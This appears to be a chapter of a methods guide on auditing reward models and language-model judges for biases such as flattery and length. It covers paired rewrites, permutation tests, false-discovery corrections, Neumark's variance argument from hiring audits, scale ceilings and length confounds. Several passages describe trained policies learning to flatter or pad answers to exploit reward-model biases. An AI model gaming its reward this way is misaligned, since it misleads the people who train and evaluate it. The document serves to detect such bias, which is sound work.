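A permutation test makes fewer assumptions about how the differences are distributed. If the feature has no effect, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. The auditor flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as large as the observed one. If the flattering version scores higher in all five of five pairs, only the observed sign pattern, out of 32 possible, gives an average that high, so the one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03.

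Both tests treat the pairs as independent, but often they aren't. Ten flattering rewrites of one answer resemble one another more than rewrites of ten different answers do. If an audit uses 50 prompts with ten pairs each, and the differences within a prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 500 pairs carry about as much information as 135 independent ones. Flipping or resampling all the pairs from one prompt together accounts for this. Adding prompts usually helps more than adding rewrites of the same responses.

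Résumé templates are a similar source of variation in hiring studies. If the applications with Black-sounding names happen to use weaker templates, employers' reactions to the templates look like reactions to race. Vohra and Ravikiran found this fault in their own work. After they reworded the instructions for rating job applications from 1 to 5, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with white names averaged 3.43. But a scheduling rule had paired the names with different applications, and those same applications had averaged 2.96 and 3.39 under the original wording. The gap almost disappeared when they compared names on the same applications.

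A paired audit avoids this problem within each pair, but the problem can return when an auditor compares features or groups of prompts. If the rewriter fails to edit flattery in many long responses and the auditor discards them, the effect of flattery is estimated on mostly short responses and isn't comparable with an effect of length estimated on all responses.

Rewriters also vary, and averaging over several can hide a result that depends on just one. Wang and colleagues therefore computed a p-value for each of their three rewriters and combined the p-values with a partial conjunction test to check whether an effect held for at least a chosen number of rewriters.

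### *Reward Auditor* as a worked method

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) built a permutation test into a procedure for checking reward models and applied it to 26 of them. The procedure takes a prompt $x$, a better response $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the model's scores for the two responses into its confidence in the better one, $M$. It then perturbs the data, recalculates the confidence as $M'$, and tests whether it has fallen on average.

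The table lists their ten perturbations and, for each, the number of models whose confidence fell by a statistically significant amount on everyday chat questions. The first five change the prompt and the last five change the responses.

| Perturbation | Models affected, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Quotation marks or other emphasis around the prompt | 2 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | 3 |
| Irrelevant username after the prompt | 12 |
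| Irrelevant web link after the prompt | 13 |
| Typing errors | 11 |
| Longer, more detailed responses | 4 |
| Headings, lists and other Markdown formatting | 9 |
| Synonyms for key words | 20 |
| Translation into another language | 22 |
| Translation with added detail and formatting | 11 |

For each perturbation, the test flips the signs of the differences $M - M'$ at random $B$ times and counts how many times, $c$, the flipped data give a t-statistic at least as large as the real one. The p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$. Adding 1 to $c$ and $B$ counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero.

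They prefer this test to an ordinary t-test because the differences were often far from normally distributed. Under one perturbation, the t-test's p-values had a correlation of −0.02 with those of a standard rank-based test, compared with 0.97 for the permutation test. Such a large gap is surprising, because a t-test and its sign-flipping version usually give almost the same p-value once there are about a hundred pairs. Something else about how they ran the tests may have contributed.

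A tiny loss of confidence can be statistically significant if there are enough pairs. Zang and colleagues therefore also calculate an effect size, the average loss divided by its standard deviation:

$$\hat{e} = \frac{\overline{M - M'}}{s_{M-M'}}$$

A model fails only if the p-value is below the chosen threshold and the effect size $\hat{e}$ exceeds a margin $m$ set by the auditor. The second condition is a good idea, but $\hat{e}$ depends on how consistent a loss is as well as how large. If confidence falls by 0.01 on average with a standard deviation of 0.02, the effect size is 0.5. If it falls by 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.40, the effect size is only 0.25, though the average loss is ten times as large. An auditor who cares about the average loss should set the margin in units of confidence or reward.

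The margin also has to be set independently of the test. When Zang and colleagues related these losses to the performance of trained policies, they set the margin to the largest effect that was not statistically significant. If every model is tested on the same number of pairs, checking effects against this margin adds almost nothing to the significance test.

*Reward Auditor* measures a model's confidence in its preference between two responses, not how much a feature changes the reward. If lengthening both responses raises both scores by 1, the gap between them stays the same and so does the confidence, even though the model favours length. The low count for longer responses in the table is therefore not evidence that the models lack a length bias.

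The procedure also has no control edit, although its synonym perturbation is close to one. Since synonyms alone reduced the confidence of 20 models, some of the losses under translation or reformatting may reflect a general sensitivity to wording. Matching the edits for size and testing the difference between their effects would show how much of the loss is due to that sensitivity.

Two of the paper's examples show why the pairs need checking too. In the synonym example, the original response calls a Danish pork dish "roast beef", and the edited version drops the mistake. In the length example, the question is which weekday falls on the 23rd of a month that starts on a Monday. The original response correctly gives Tuesday, but the longer version gives Wednesday. A reward model that changed its score for either edit might have been responding to accuracy rather than to word choice or length.

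### Correcting for many features

The table above summarises 260 tests. If none of the perturbations had any effect, about 13 tests would still fall below the 5% threshold by chance. In fact, 107 did, so chance can't explain the overall pattern, but some of the individual results are probably false alarms.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient and controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the features an audit flags. It sorts the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

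$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{\alpha k}{L}$$

then flags the first $k$ features. Suppose an audit of ten features gives p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.015, 0.024, 0.035, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Without correction, six are significant at 5%. Bonferroni keeps the two below 0.005, and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps five, since 0.024 is below 0.05 × 5/10 but 0.035 is above 0.05 × 6/10.

Zang and colleagues use a version that accounts for groups, because real effects may be more common among changes to responses than among changes to prompts. It divides each test's threshold by an estimate of the probability that the feature has no effect. If that estimate were 0.5 for the feature with a p-value of 0.035 and 1 for the others, its threshold would double to 0.06 and the audit would flag it too. This version finds more real effects when the estimates are good, but an auditor must choose the groups before seeing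 which results they would make significant.

The correction should cover every feature the auditor tried, including those later dropped. This is hard when a program generates and discards hundreds of candidates, as in the search by Wang and colleagues. They applied a Bonferroni correction to the candidates that reached their validation stage, then tested the 17 that passed on prompts not used in the search. Only 10 of the 17 met the stricter threshold of 0.01 for both the reward model and the judge. Testing on new prompts is the simplest protection in such cases, because a feature that looked good by luck during the search has no advantage on them.

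## Choosing the score to report

An auditor can apply a significance test to the average reward difference, the win rate or almost any other summary of the pairs, and different summaries can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose adding flattery raises the score by 0.2 in 70% of pairs and lowers it by 1.0 in the other 30%. The win rate is 70%, so the reward model appears to favour flattery. But the average reward difference is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 1.0 = −0.16, so the model appears to penalise it.

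### Counting pairs or averaging them

The win rate counts every pair equally, however small the difference in score, while the average lets a few large differences outweigh many small ones. Which one matters depends on whether a policy can choose when to use the feature. Reinforcement learning raises average reward, so a policy that had to flatter on every prompt or on none would learn not to flatter. A policy that could tell the two groups of prompts apart would learn to flatter on the 70% where flattery raises the score, gaining 0.14 per prompt on average. To predict this, the auditor has to report the average gain and the average loss separately, and read the prompts on which flattery lowered the score.

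Converting each difference into a Bradley-Terry probability before averaging lets large differences count for more than small ones without letting any single pair dominate. For example, differences of 0.2 and −1.0 become 55% and 27%, which average about 41%.

The average reward difference also depends on the model's units. ArmoRM gave the sample responses scores of around 0.1, while the model that scored the misspelt film review gave −7.6 and −5.6. A difference of 0.05 would be large for ArmoRM and trivial for the other model. Dividing each model's average difference by the standard deviation of its scores on ordinary responses makes the differences roughly comparable. The win rate has no units, but it doesn't measure how large the difference is.

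*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) shows that two raters can produce similar win rates but disagree about the size of an improvement. The study compared raw code recovered from machine code with versions that a language model had tidied. A human rater and a language-model judge scored the same 20 pairs, and each preferred the tidied version in at least 18. But the judge's average gap between the versions was 2.8 times the human's, almost entirely because the judge scored the raw code lower. With one human rater and 20 pairs, the study can't show which of them was wrong.

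Correlations also miss a constant shift in scores. If flattery added exactly 2 points to every score, the scores with and without it would correlate perfectly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that mark essays, found that all its judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, although some marked considerably more severely than others, which could affect whether a student passes.

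Some audits of judges report how often an edit reverses the verdict. *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University found that GPT-4o changed its choice in 39.4% of cases after they recast answers as comprehensive lists, and that reversals averaged 28.6% over five presentation features. A reversal rate doesn't show whether the edit helped or hurt the edited answer. It also depends on how close the answers' scores were before the edit, since an edit worth half a point can reverse a verdict only if the scores were less than half a point apart. The same judge would therefore reverse more often on close pairs than on lopsided ones.

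### Equal averages, unequal callbacks

Any measure with a cut-off has a less obvious problem, which Heckman and Siegelman identified in hiring studies in 1993. Neumark sets it out with a simple model of an employer who calls an applicant back if the applicant's apparent productivity exceeds a bar $c$:

$$\beta X + U + \gamma R > c$$

Here $X$ is the quality of the résumé, $U$ is everything relevant that the résumé doesn't show, $R$ is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white ones, and $\gamma$ is the effect of discrimination. Neumark supposes that employers guess at $U$ with some error, or that firms value it differently.

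If $U$ follows a normal distribution with an average of zero in both groups, and standard deviations $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_W$, the callback rates are

$$P_{\text{Black}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta X + \gamma - c}{\sigma_B}\right), \qquad P_{\text{white}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta X - c}{\sigma_W}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Now remove discrimination by setting $\gamma$ to zero. The two rates still differ if the standard deviations do.

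| Résumé quality | Callback rate, spread of 1 | Callback rate, spread of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below the bar | 16% | 25% |
| At the bar | 50% | 50% |
| One unit above the bar | 84% | 75% |

An applicant with a weak résumé gets a call only if the employer thinks their unseen qualities are unusually good, and one with a strong résumé misses out only if the employer thinks those qualities are unusually poor. Both cases are more common in the group with the wider spread, so that group gets more calls when résumés are weak and fewer when they are strong. This produces a gap of 9 percentage points in one direction or the other, even though the résumés are equally good and the employer applies the same bar to everyone. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of 3.2 points.

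Researchers usually can't tell the direction of this error because they don't know how their invented résumés compare with those of the real applicants. Neumark writes that weak résumés produce few callbacks, and therefore little evidence, while strong ones may look overqualified for the job.

### Which reward measures have the same problem

The cut-off causes the problem. If employers answered with a wage offer instead of a yes or a no, the difference between the average offers would equal $\gamma$ regardless of the spreads. Neumark makes a similar point about audits that collect price quotes for cars, where the problem is simpler. A reward score resembles a wage offer in this respect, but Neumark's model concerns only employers, so the extension to reward models that follows is an inference from it.

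Suppose the scores of plain responses have a standard deviation of 1, and flattery raises some scores and lowers others by the same amount, so the average doesn't change but the standard deviation grows to 1.5. The table shows the value each measure would have.

| Measure | Plain versions | Flattering versions |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, relative to the plain versions | 0 | 0 |
| Share that beat a fixed rival answer scoring 1 above average | 16% | 25% |
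| Share that beat a fixed rival answer scoring 1 below average | 84% | 75% |
| Share of best-of-16 winners, with eight candidates of each kind | 26% | 74% |

A benchmark that counts how often a response beats a fixed rival would therefore show a preference for flattery when the rivals are strong and a penalty for it when they are weak. Similarly, if a developer keeps only responses that score above a fixed level, flattery will make a response more likely to be kept when the level is high and less likely when it is low.

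Best-of-n selects only the highest-scoring response, so with several candidates of each kind, it favours the kind whose scores vary more. If flattery widens the spread of scores without changing their average, one plain and one flattering candidate each win half the time. With eight of each, the best flattering response usually beats the best plain one. This holds if the extra spread arises among responses to the same prompt. If flattery instead raises the score of every response to some prompts and lowers the score of every response to others, it will win on the first group of prompts and lose on the second.

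Neumark regards the effect of spread as an artefact in hiring studies, because researchers send out résumés of nearly the same quality while real applicants vary widely. In best-of-n selection the effect is real, and a developer who picks the best of 16 responses will end up with a flattering one about three times in four, even though the average reward difference is zero. Anyone auditing a model intended for best-of-n should therefore run the selection with the same n and count how often the feature appears among the winners.

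Measures without a sharp cut-off can also respond to spread if they are nonlinear functions of the score. Zang and colleagues' *Reward Auditor* uses the Bradley-Terry probability that the better response wins. If the better response leads by 2 points in every pair, that probability is 88%. If an edit changes the lead to 1 point in half the pairs and 3 points in the rest, the average lead is still 2, but the average probability falls to 84%, which could show up in the test as a loss of confidence.

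The win rate within pairs is less sensitive to extra spread in the reward differences, but spread can still affect it. If the feature has no effect and the differences are symmetric around zero, the win rate stays at 50% however wide the spread. If the feature has an effect, a wider spread, such as that from loosely matched pairs, moves the win rate towards 50%. A feature with a higher win rate may therefore add less reward than one whose effect varies more between responses.

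### Recovering the effect from yes-or-no data

Neumark's remedy uses applicants of different quality. Suppose the researchers send some résumés one unit below the bar and some one unit above it. Callback rates rise from 16% to 84% in the group with the narrower spread, and from 25% to 75% in the group with the wider spread. Converting each rate into a distance from the bar, in units of that group's standard deviation, gives −1 and +1 for the narrower group and −0.67 and +0.67 for the wider one.

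The same improvement in the résumé moved the narrower group by 2 standard deviations and the wider group by 1.33. If the improvement is worth the same to the employer for both groups, the wider group's standard deviation must be 1.5 times as large. Multiplying the wider group's distances by 1.5 gives −1 and +1, the same as the narrower group's, so there is no gap left for discrimination to explain. With real data, Neumark does this in one step with a heteroskedastic probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that allows the spread to differ between groups.

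The method assumes that a qualification is worth the same for both groups. If employers gave less weight to a Black applicant's degree, callbacks would respond less to qualifications, which would look like a wider spread in the regression. Résumés that vary in several ways allow a partial check. If spread is the only difference, the effect of every qualification should shrink by the same proportion. But the same pattern would appear if employers discounted all of a Black applicant's qualifications equally. The method also assumes that the unseen qualities follow a normal distribution.

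Bertrand and Mullainathan's study is one of the few with the necessary variation, because they built stronger and weaker résumés for another purpose. An ordinary regression on their data puts the callback rate for Black-sounding names 3.0 percentage points lower. Neumark's method splits the effect of race into a part due to the level of apparent productivity and a part due to its spread. Depending on the sample and the controls, the level part is between −5.4 and −8.6 points, and the spread part offsets it by 2.8 to 6.2 points. The estimated spread is 15% to 37% wider for applicants with Black-sounding names. If the résumés were weak by employers' standards, the wider spread helped those applicants and hid part of the discrimination.

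The estimates are too imprecise to establish this. The standard error of the race effect is 0.6 or 0.7 points in the ordinary regression and about 4 points for the level part, and the difference in spread could easily be due to chance. In simulations, Neumark found that the method removed the bias when its assumptions held. In the case he tried where a qualification was worth different amounts to the two groups, the method distorted the size of real discrimination. It did not reverse the sign or show discrimination where there was none.

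### What the correction did to ten field experiments

*Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (Neumark and Rich, 2019) applied the method to ten studies whose applicants varied in quality. All ten had originally found discrimination. In the four housing studies, minority applicants had received positive responses 9 to 17 percentage points less often, and the evidence of discrimination remained after the correction.

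The six labour-market studies, which include Bertrand and Mullainathan's, produced 13 estimates. Just over half fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. The table gives some of these estimates in percentage points, alongside the minority group's estimated spread relative to the majority's.

| Group and country | Ordinary estimate | Corrected estimate (standard error) | Relative spread |
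|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern men, Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Gay men, Cyprus | −41.0 | −47.6 (2.9) | 1.59 |
| Chinese applicants, Canada | −5.3 | −13.1 (4.6) | 1.46 |
| Pakistani applicants, Canada | −7.3 | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| British applicants, Canada | −3.1 | +3.1 (4.5) | 0.75 |
| Turkish men, Belgium | −8.2 | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
| Malays compared with Chinese, Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |

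Some of these changes are weaker evidence against the original findings than their number would imply. The estimate for Pakistani applicants in Canada hardly moved, and lost significance only because its standard error grew from 0.9 to 7.8 points. The Malaysian result moved by almost 40 points because of an estimate that Malays' unseen qualities vary about a ninth as much as those of Chinese applicants. That estimate is hard to believe, and a failure of the method's assumptions seems at least as likely as discrimination in favour of Malays.

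Cautious employers may avoid applicants they are unsure about, which could make a wider spread a legitimate part of what employers respond to. But Neumark and Rich point out that the minority group had the wider spread in only about half of their estimates, so caution can't be the general explanation.

An auditor with access to raw reward scores can measure the spread directly and does not need this method. The auditor can report the average reward difference as the level, and the ratio of the scores' standard deviation with the feature to their standard deviation without it as the spread. A level of zero with a ratio of 1.5 would be a warning to anyone who planned to use best-of-n. The standard deviations should come from several responses to the same prompt, since differences between prompts can otherwise dominate them.

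The correction is more useful for a judge that only passes or fails a response. The auditor can prepare a weak and a strong version of each response, both with and without flattery, and compare how much the pass rate rises with quality. The correction again assumes that quality affects the judge equally with and without flattery. If flattery makes the judge less sensitive to quality, pass rates will rise less among the flattering versions, and the correction will treat this as extra spread. But a judge that stops distinguishing good flattering answers from bad ones may be a worse problem than one that gives every flattering answer a small bonus.

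Raw scores separate the two possibilities. The quantity to calculate is

$$\big[r(\text{strong, flattering}) - r(\text{weak, flattering})\big] - \big[r(\text{strong, plain}) - r(\text{weak, plain})\big]$$

averaged over the responses. A negative value means that flattery reduces the reward for quality.

Answers of known quality also give the auditor a better unit than points. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) set the ends of its judges' scale using answers that its benchmarks listed as correct or incorrect, after checking whether the judges could tell them apart. On a scale from 1 to 5, correct answers averaged 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59. When the judges could see the right answer, the gap grew to 3.30. A flattery bonus of 0.3 points would equal 19% of the first gap but only 9% of the second. Dividing by the gap also lets the auditor compare a feature's effect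 across reward models that use different units.

### Ratings, decisions and rankings

An auditor who uses a language-model judge also chooses the form of its answer, such as a rating or a ranking. In a study of charitable aid, Lukk (2026) found that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when ranking requests side by side. If this happened generally, the direction of the bias an audit found would depend on the format.

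Vohra and Ravikiran designed their audit of job, loan and emergency-care decisions to test for this reversal. Across 40,726 requests, the models rated an application from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, or ranked four applications. They did not find the reversal. In the hiring task, the estimated difference between the formats was 0.01, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. The interval includes a reversal of the size Lukk reported, so the main test alone does little to show whether the reversal occurs.

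The individual formats gave more similar results. Ratings favoured Black applicants by 0.047 points, about half of Lukk's figure, but the advantage was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Acceptance rates differed by 0.2 percentage points on a base of 56%, and rankings by 0.03 positions, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. But Vohra and Ravikiran let the models declare ties, while the earlier study forced a strict order. They acknowledge that part of the original reversal may come from the forced order.

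Whenever the four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them all equal. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so this format can't measure a racial preference, and the ties aren't evidence that the models were concealing one. Vohra and Ravikiran had to rely on rankings in which the applications also differed in quality, with race balanced across the quality levels.

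A judge shown two nearly identical responses may call many ties, and the win rate then depends on how the auditor counts them. Suppose that in 100 pairs the judge prefers the flattering version 15 times, prefers the plain one 5 times and calls 80 ties. The flattering version's win rate is 15% if ties count as losses, 75% if the auditor drops them and 55% if each counts as half a win. The auditor can avoid choosing among these by reporting the number of wins, losses and ties.

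Applicants listed first also gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings. The difference between those two effects could be chance, but the comparison shows that an auditor can easily mistake a position effect for bias if one version tends to come first. Showing every pair in both orders prevents this. Ordinary reward models have no such order effect, and exact ties are rare.

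Pass-or-fail verdicts introduce errors of their own. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones. If the true share of correct answers is $\theta$, the judge will report

$$0.9\,\theta + 0.3\,(1-\theta) = 0.3 + 0.6\,\theta$$

A true rate of 20% appears as 42%, and a true rate of 80% appears as 78%. An edit that improved accuracy by 10 points would seem to improve it by 6. An auditor who knows the two error rates can reverse the formula and recover $\theta$.

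In a paired audit, the auditor should also estimate the judge's error rates separately for each version, using answers known to be right or wrong, because the edit may change those rates. If a confident tone leads the judge to accept 40% of incorrect answers instead of 30%, confident versions will pass more often with no change in accuracy. This leniency is the bias the auditor is looking for, but an auditor who used the same error rates to correct both versions would mistake it for a gain in accuracy.

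### Scales with a top and a bottom

The average avoids the variance problem only if the score can move freely in both directions. Suppose a judge rates responses from 1 to 5, and a set of responses all deserve a 5. An edit makes half of them better by one point and half worse by one point. The judge can't give a 6, so the improved responses still get 5 and the others get 4. The average falls to 4.5, and the judge seems to penalise the edit. At the bottom of the scale, the same edit would seem to earn a bonus. The wider spread alone produces a difference in averages, as it does in callback rates. This is again an inference from Neumark's argument, but it relies only on arithmetic.

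Limits on the score can also make a feature's effect appear to depend on something else. If flattery adds a point to every response but the scale stops at 5, a 3 becomes a 4 while a 5 stays a 5, and an auditor may conclude that flattery helps only weak answers. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which studies how combinations of attributes affect models' answers, measured how often this happens. It built datasets in which the effects only added up, then rounded every value to the nearest permitted answer and capped values at the ends of the scale. In 19 of 20 settings, a test designed to find a combined effect by chance in 5% of such cases found one more often than that. These combined effects exist in the rounded answers but not in the underlying scores.

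A judge that rarely uses the bottom of its scale can also create a floor. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions, and compares each test conversation with a control. One judge gave the controls an average of 0.29, while a second, which rarely gave a zero, gave them 1.21, leaving less room for a difference. The test conversations scored below their controls in 1 of 24 comparisons with the first judge and 8 of 24 with the second. Both judges ranked the chatbots almost identically (rank correlation 0.98), so an auditor who checked only the ranking would have missed the change in the effects.

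The steps of a rating scale may be unequal even away from its ends. Suppose moving from 4 to 5 takes three times as much improvement as moving from 3 to 4. An edit that raises 40% of responses from 4 to 5 and lowers 60% from 4 to 3 reduces the average rating by 0.2, but it raises average underlying quality by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, in units of the step from 3 to 4. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that averaging ratings as if the steps were equal can reverse estimated effects, and that more data will not help. It recommends a many-facet Rasch model, which uses the ratings to estimate the position of each step, the severity of each judge and the difficulty of each item.

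A simpler way to check for a limit is to count how many ratings lie at each end of the scale in both versions, then see whether the effect persists among responses with room to move. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did this after finding that exposure to earlier scores tended to lower judges' ratings. The ceiling might have explained the result, because ratings close to the maximum of 5 can fall further than they can rise. But ratings also fell by an average of 0.23 (interval 0.10 to 0.34) in cases away from the ceiling, and the study concluded that the ceiling was not a sufficient explanation.

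A Tobit model estimates what the effect would have been without the scale's limits, by treating a 5 as "at least 5" and a 1 as "at most 1". *The As-If Machine* (2026) used one in survey experiments on how personalised AI-written scenarios change people's attitudes to policy risks. In its second experiment, the scenarios raised the share of people giving the maximum answer by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points on each of the seven attitude questions, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. But the usual form of the model assumes that the underlying spread is the same with and without the treatment, so an edit that widens the spread can bias its estimate too.

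## Auditing for length

Policies write longer answers after training on a reward model, and *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced the problem to the reward models. Researchers had noticed the longer answers early on but mostly blamed the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on human comparisons of answers to general questions, one on upvotes for technical answers, and one on artificially generated preferences between dialogue replies. Their scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

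"A Long Way to Go" measures how much of the reward gained in training came with extra length. It sorts responses from before and after training into 20-token bands by length and compares rewards only within each band. On general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and gains within bands made up 2% of the total gain. The share was 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical answers, which were already close to the length limit before training.

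They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length, $1 - |\text{length}/L - 1|$, where $L$ is a target. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons, against 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained on the real reward models. The judges were language models that may themselves favour length. But training for length must have changed something besides length, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons, even though on general questions the picked answers were longer than those of the length-trained policy.

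The 98% of the gain that came with longer answers includes everything long answers have more of, such as examples and explanations, so none of this shows that the reward models valued length itself. Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. For general questions, the correlation with length fell to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Either the model had learned little except length, or the balancing also removed much of the evidence about quality.

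### Length and information

A longer answer usually contains more information, and this is the main confound in any audit for length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality that a judge sees in an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers traits that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length.

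One test separated length from content by having GPT-4 compare altered answers to 805 instructions with its own ordinary answers. Answers pasted three times, which were longer but added no information, won less than half the time. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also did badly. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. GPT-4 therefore favoured longer answers when they added relevant information, but not when they repeated themselves or strayed from the topic.

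The experiment has some weaknesses. Hu and colleagues measured information by conditional entropy, roughly how hard the text is to predict from the instruction, but an irrelevant fact can be as hard to predict as a useful one. Repeating a whole answer three times is such an obvious fault that subtler padding might have done better. GPT-4 also compared two answers side by side, which a reward model doesn't do.

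### Three versions of each answer

An auditor can apply the same idea to a reward model by writing one short version of each answer and two longer versions with about the same number of words.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 |
| Padded, with no new content | 0.9 |
| Long, with new facts | 1.6 |

An audit that compared only the short version with the long, factual one would report that length is worth 0.6. The padded version shows that extra words alone cost 0.1, and that the new facts are worth 0.7 at equal length:

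$$\underbrace{1.6 - 1.0}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{(0.9 - 1.0)}_{\text{padding}} + \underbrace{(1.6 - 0.9)}_{\text{new facts}}$$

A developer who saw only the total of 0.6 might add a length penalty, which would discourage added facts as well as added words. If the padded version had scored 1.5, the total would still be 0.6, but almost all of it would be a reward for padding.

The result may depend on the kind of padding, since padding can itself be a fault. He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*, designed a measure of dialogue that gives no credit for irrelevant text and diminishing credit for redundant text. They tested it by adding irrelevant, redundant and new relevant text in set proportions. An auditor can likewise pad one version of a response with repeated points, another with filler phrases and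 a third with true but irrelevant remarks. If only the repetitive version loses reward, the model is penalising repetition, and reporting a length penalty would be wrong.

A fourth version, which states the new facts in as few words as possible, shows whether wordiness has the same effect on an informative answer as on a thin one. If it scores 1.7, wordiness lowers the score by 0.1 in both cases. If it scores 1.6, wordiness doesn't lower the score when the answer is informative.

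The added facts have to be true and relevant, and even then a good reward model may not reward them. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model scores answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" as they unfold. The bare answer "Rome" scored highest. Starting with "It is" lowered the score until the word "Rome" appeared. Adding that Rome is also known as The Eternal City lowered the score at first, and the score recovered only partly once it was clear that the addition was correct. An auditor could find that both padding and facts lower the reward on a question like this, and have no reason to call either result a bias.

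The auditor should also test more than one amount of padding. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the relation between length and reward is nonlinear, so the effect of lengthening an answer from 50 words to 100 may be a poor predictor of the effect of lengthening it from 400 to 800. If a reward model favours medium-length answers, a single comparison of a short answer with a long one could even show no difference in reward.

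### Varying length and content in turn

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) made both kinds of comparison on a large scale in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They used GPT-4o-mini to make content-fixed pairs, which differ in length but keep the same meaning, by adding or deleting filler, repeating or pruning sentences, paraphrasing, or changing the format. For the length-fixed pairs, which differ in content but stay roughly the same length, the model removed details, substituted other information, or turned figures of speech into literal statements.

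One study divided response lengths into five bands, treated responses in the same band as equally long, and trained a classifier to check whether the edits preserved meaning. It produced about 945,000 pairs from 50,000 comparisons, and the checks removed fewer than 1% of them. Either the edits were very good or the checks were lenient. Some of the content-fixed pairs also differ in format as well as length, and reward models are known to respond to format.

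One audit tested a reward model for length bias by changing the length of one of two original responses and checking whether the model's preference reversed. A pair counted as length-biased if more than half of its edited versions reversed the preference. By this rule, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.43%) were biased.

This doesn't mean that length decides nearly half of all preferences. Kim and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the preferred response was clearly longer, about a third of the original dataset. Reversals are also more likely when the two scores start out close. Without a control edit, nobody can tell how many preferences would have reversed after a paraphrase of the same length.

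Kim and colleagues then used the reversals to retrain the reward model. Suppose the model favours a long response A over a shorter B, but favours B once A has been cut to B's length. They trained the model to rank B above the shortened A, reasoning that only A's length had put it ahead. But if the cut removed a useful fact, the model was right to change its preference, and the new label teaches it that B's content was better than the original A's. They acknowledge that the method assumes content and length can be cleanly separated.

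One test of the improvement used chatbot arena votes in which people had preferred a much shorter response. The original reward model agreed with people in 24.9% of these pairs, and two retrained versions agreed in 49.3% and 50.8%, which is about the 50% expected from chance. On RewardBench, the average accuracy of the original and retrained models was also close to 50%. The retraining clearly removed a preference for length, but these tests don't show that a better judgement of content replaced it. There is some evidence that it did from a policy trained on one of the retrained models, which had a length-adjusted win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for a policy trained on the original.

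### What the double rewrite found

Reber and colleagues used their double rewrite to measure how length affects reward scores on film reviews and ELI5, a collection of forum answers that explain things in simple terms. The effect was much smaller than the gap between the average scores of long and short responses, so they suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages.

The clearest example is a reward model that the company NCSOFT built to correct several biases in an earlier model, FsfairX, including a bias towards length. The double rewrite showed less improvement than the averages had. It also suggested that the new model might have begun to penalise complex writing.

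The small effects could also come from the double rewrite itself. Reber and colleagues published scores from ArmoRM for eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers that GPT-4o had rewritten for length. Averaging them by the length of the original gives these estimates of the effect of being longer:

| Original answers | Estimate from one rewrite | Estimate from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | +0.029 | +0.004 |
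| Four long answers | +0.009 | 0.000 |

Lengthening the short answers raised their scores by 0.029 on average, but shortening them again lowered the scores by only 0.004. Most of the gain therefore came from changes that the second rewrite didn't undo. Some of it probably came from tidier writing, since one of the originals was a forum post with no capital letters. Some also came from added content. For example, one original answer listed "Smaller form factors available" among the advantages of solid-state drives. After both rewrites, the shortened version still explained that the drives are smaller than hard disks and ideal for compact devices.

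In an audit of length alone, the double rewrite correctly cancels the tidying and facts that both versions share. But a second version that keeps much of the added text may not be very short. Suppose the first rewrite lengthens an answer from 100 words to 200 and the second shortens it only to 160. The two versions then differ by 40 words instead of 100, and even a strong length bias would look weak. Reporting the word counts of both rewrites would reveal this, and dividing the reward difference by the difference in word count would partly correct it.

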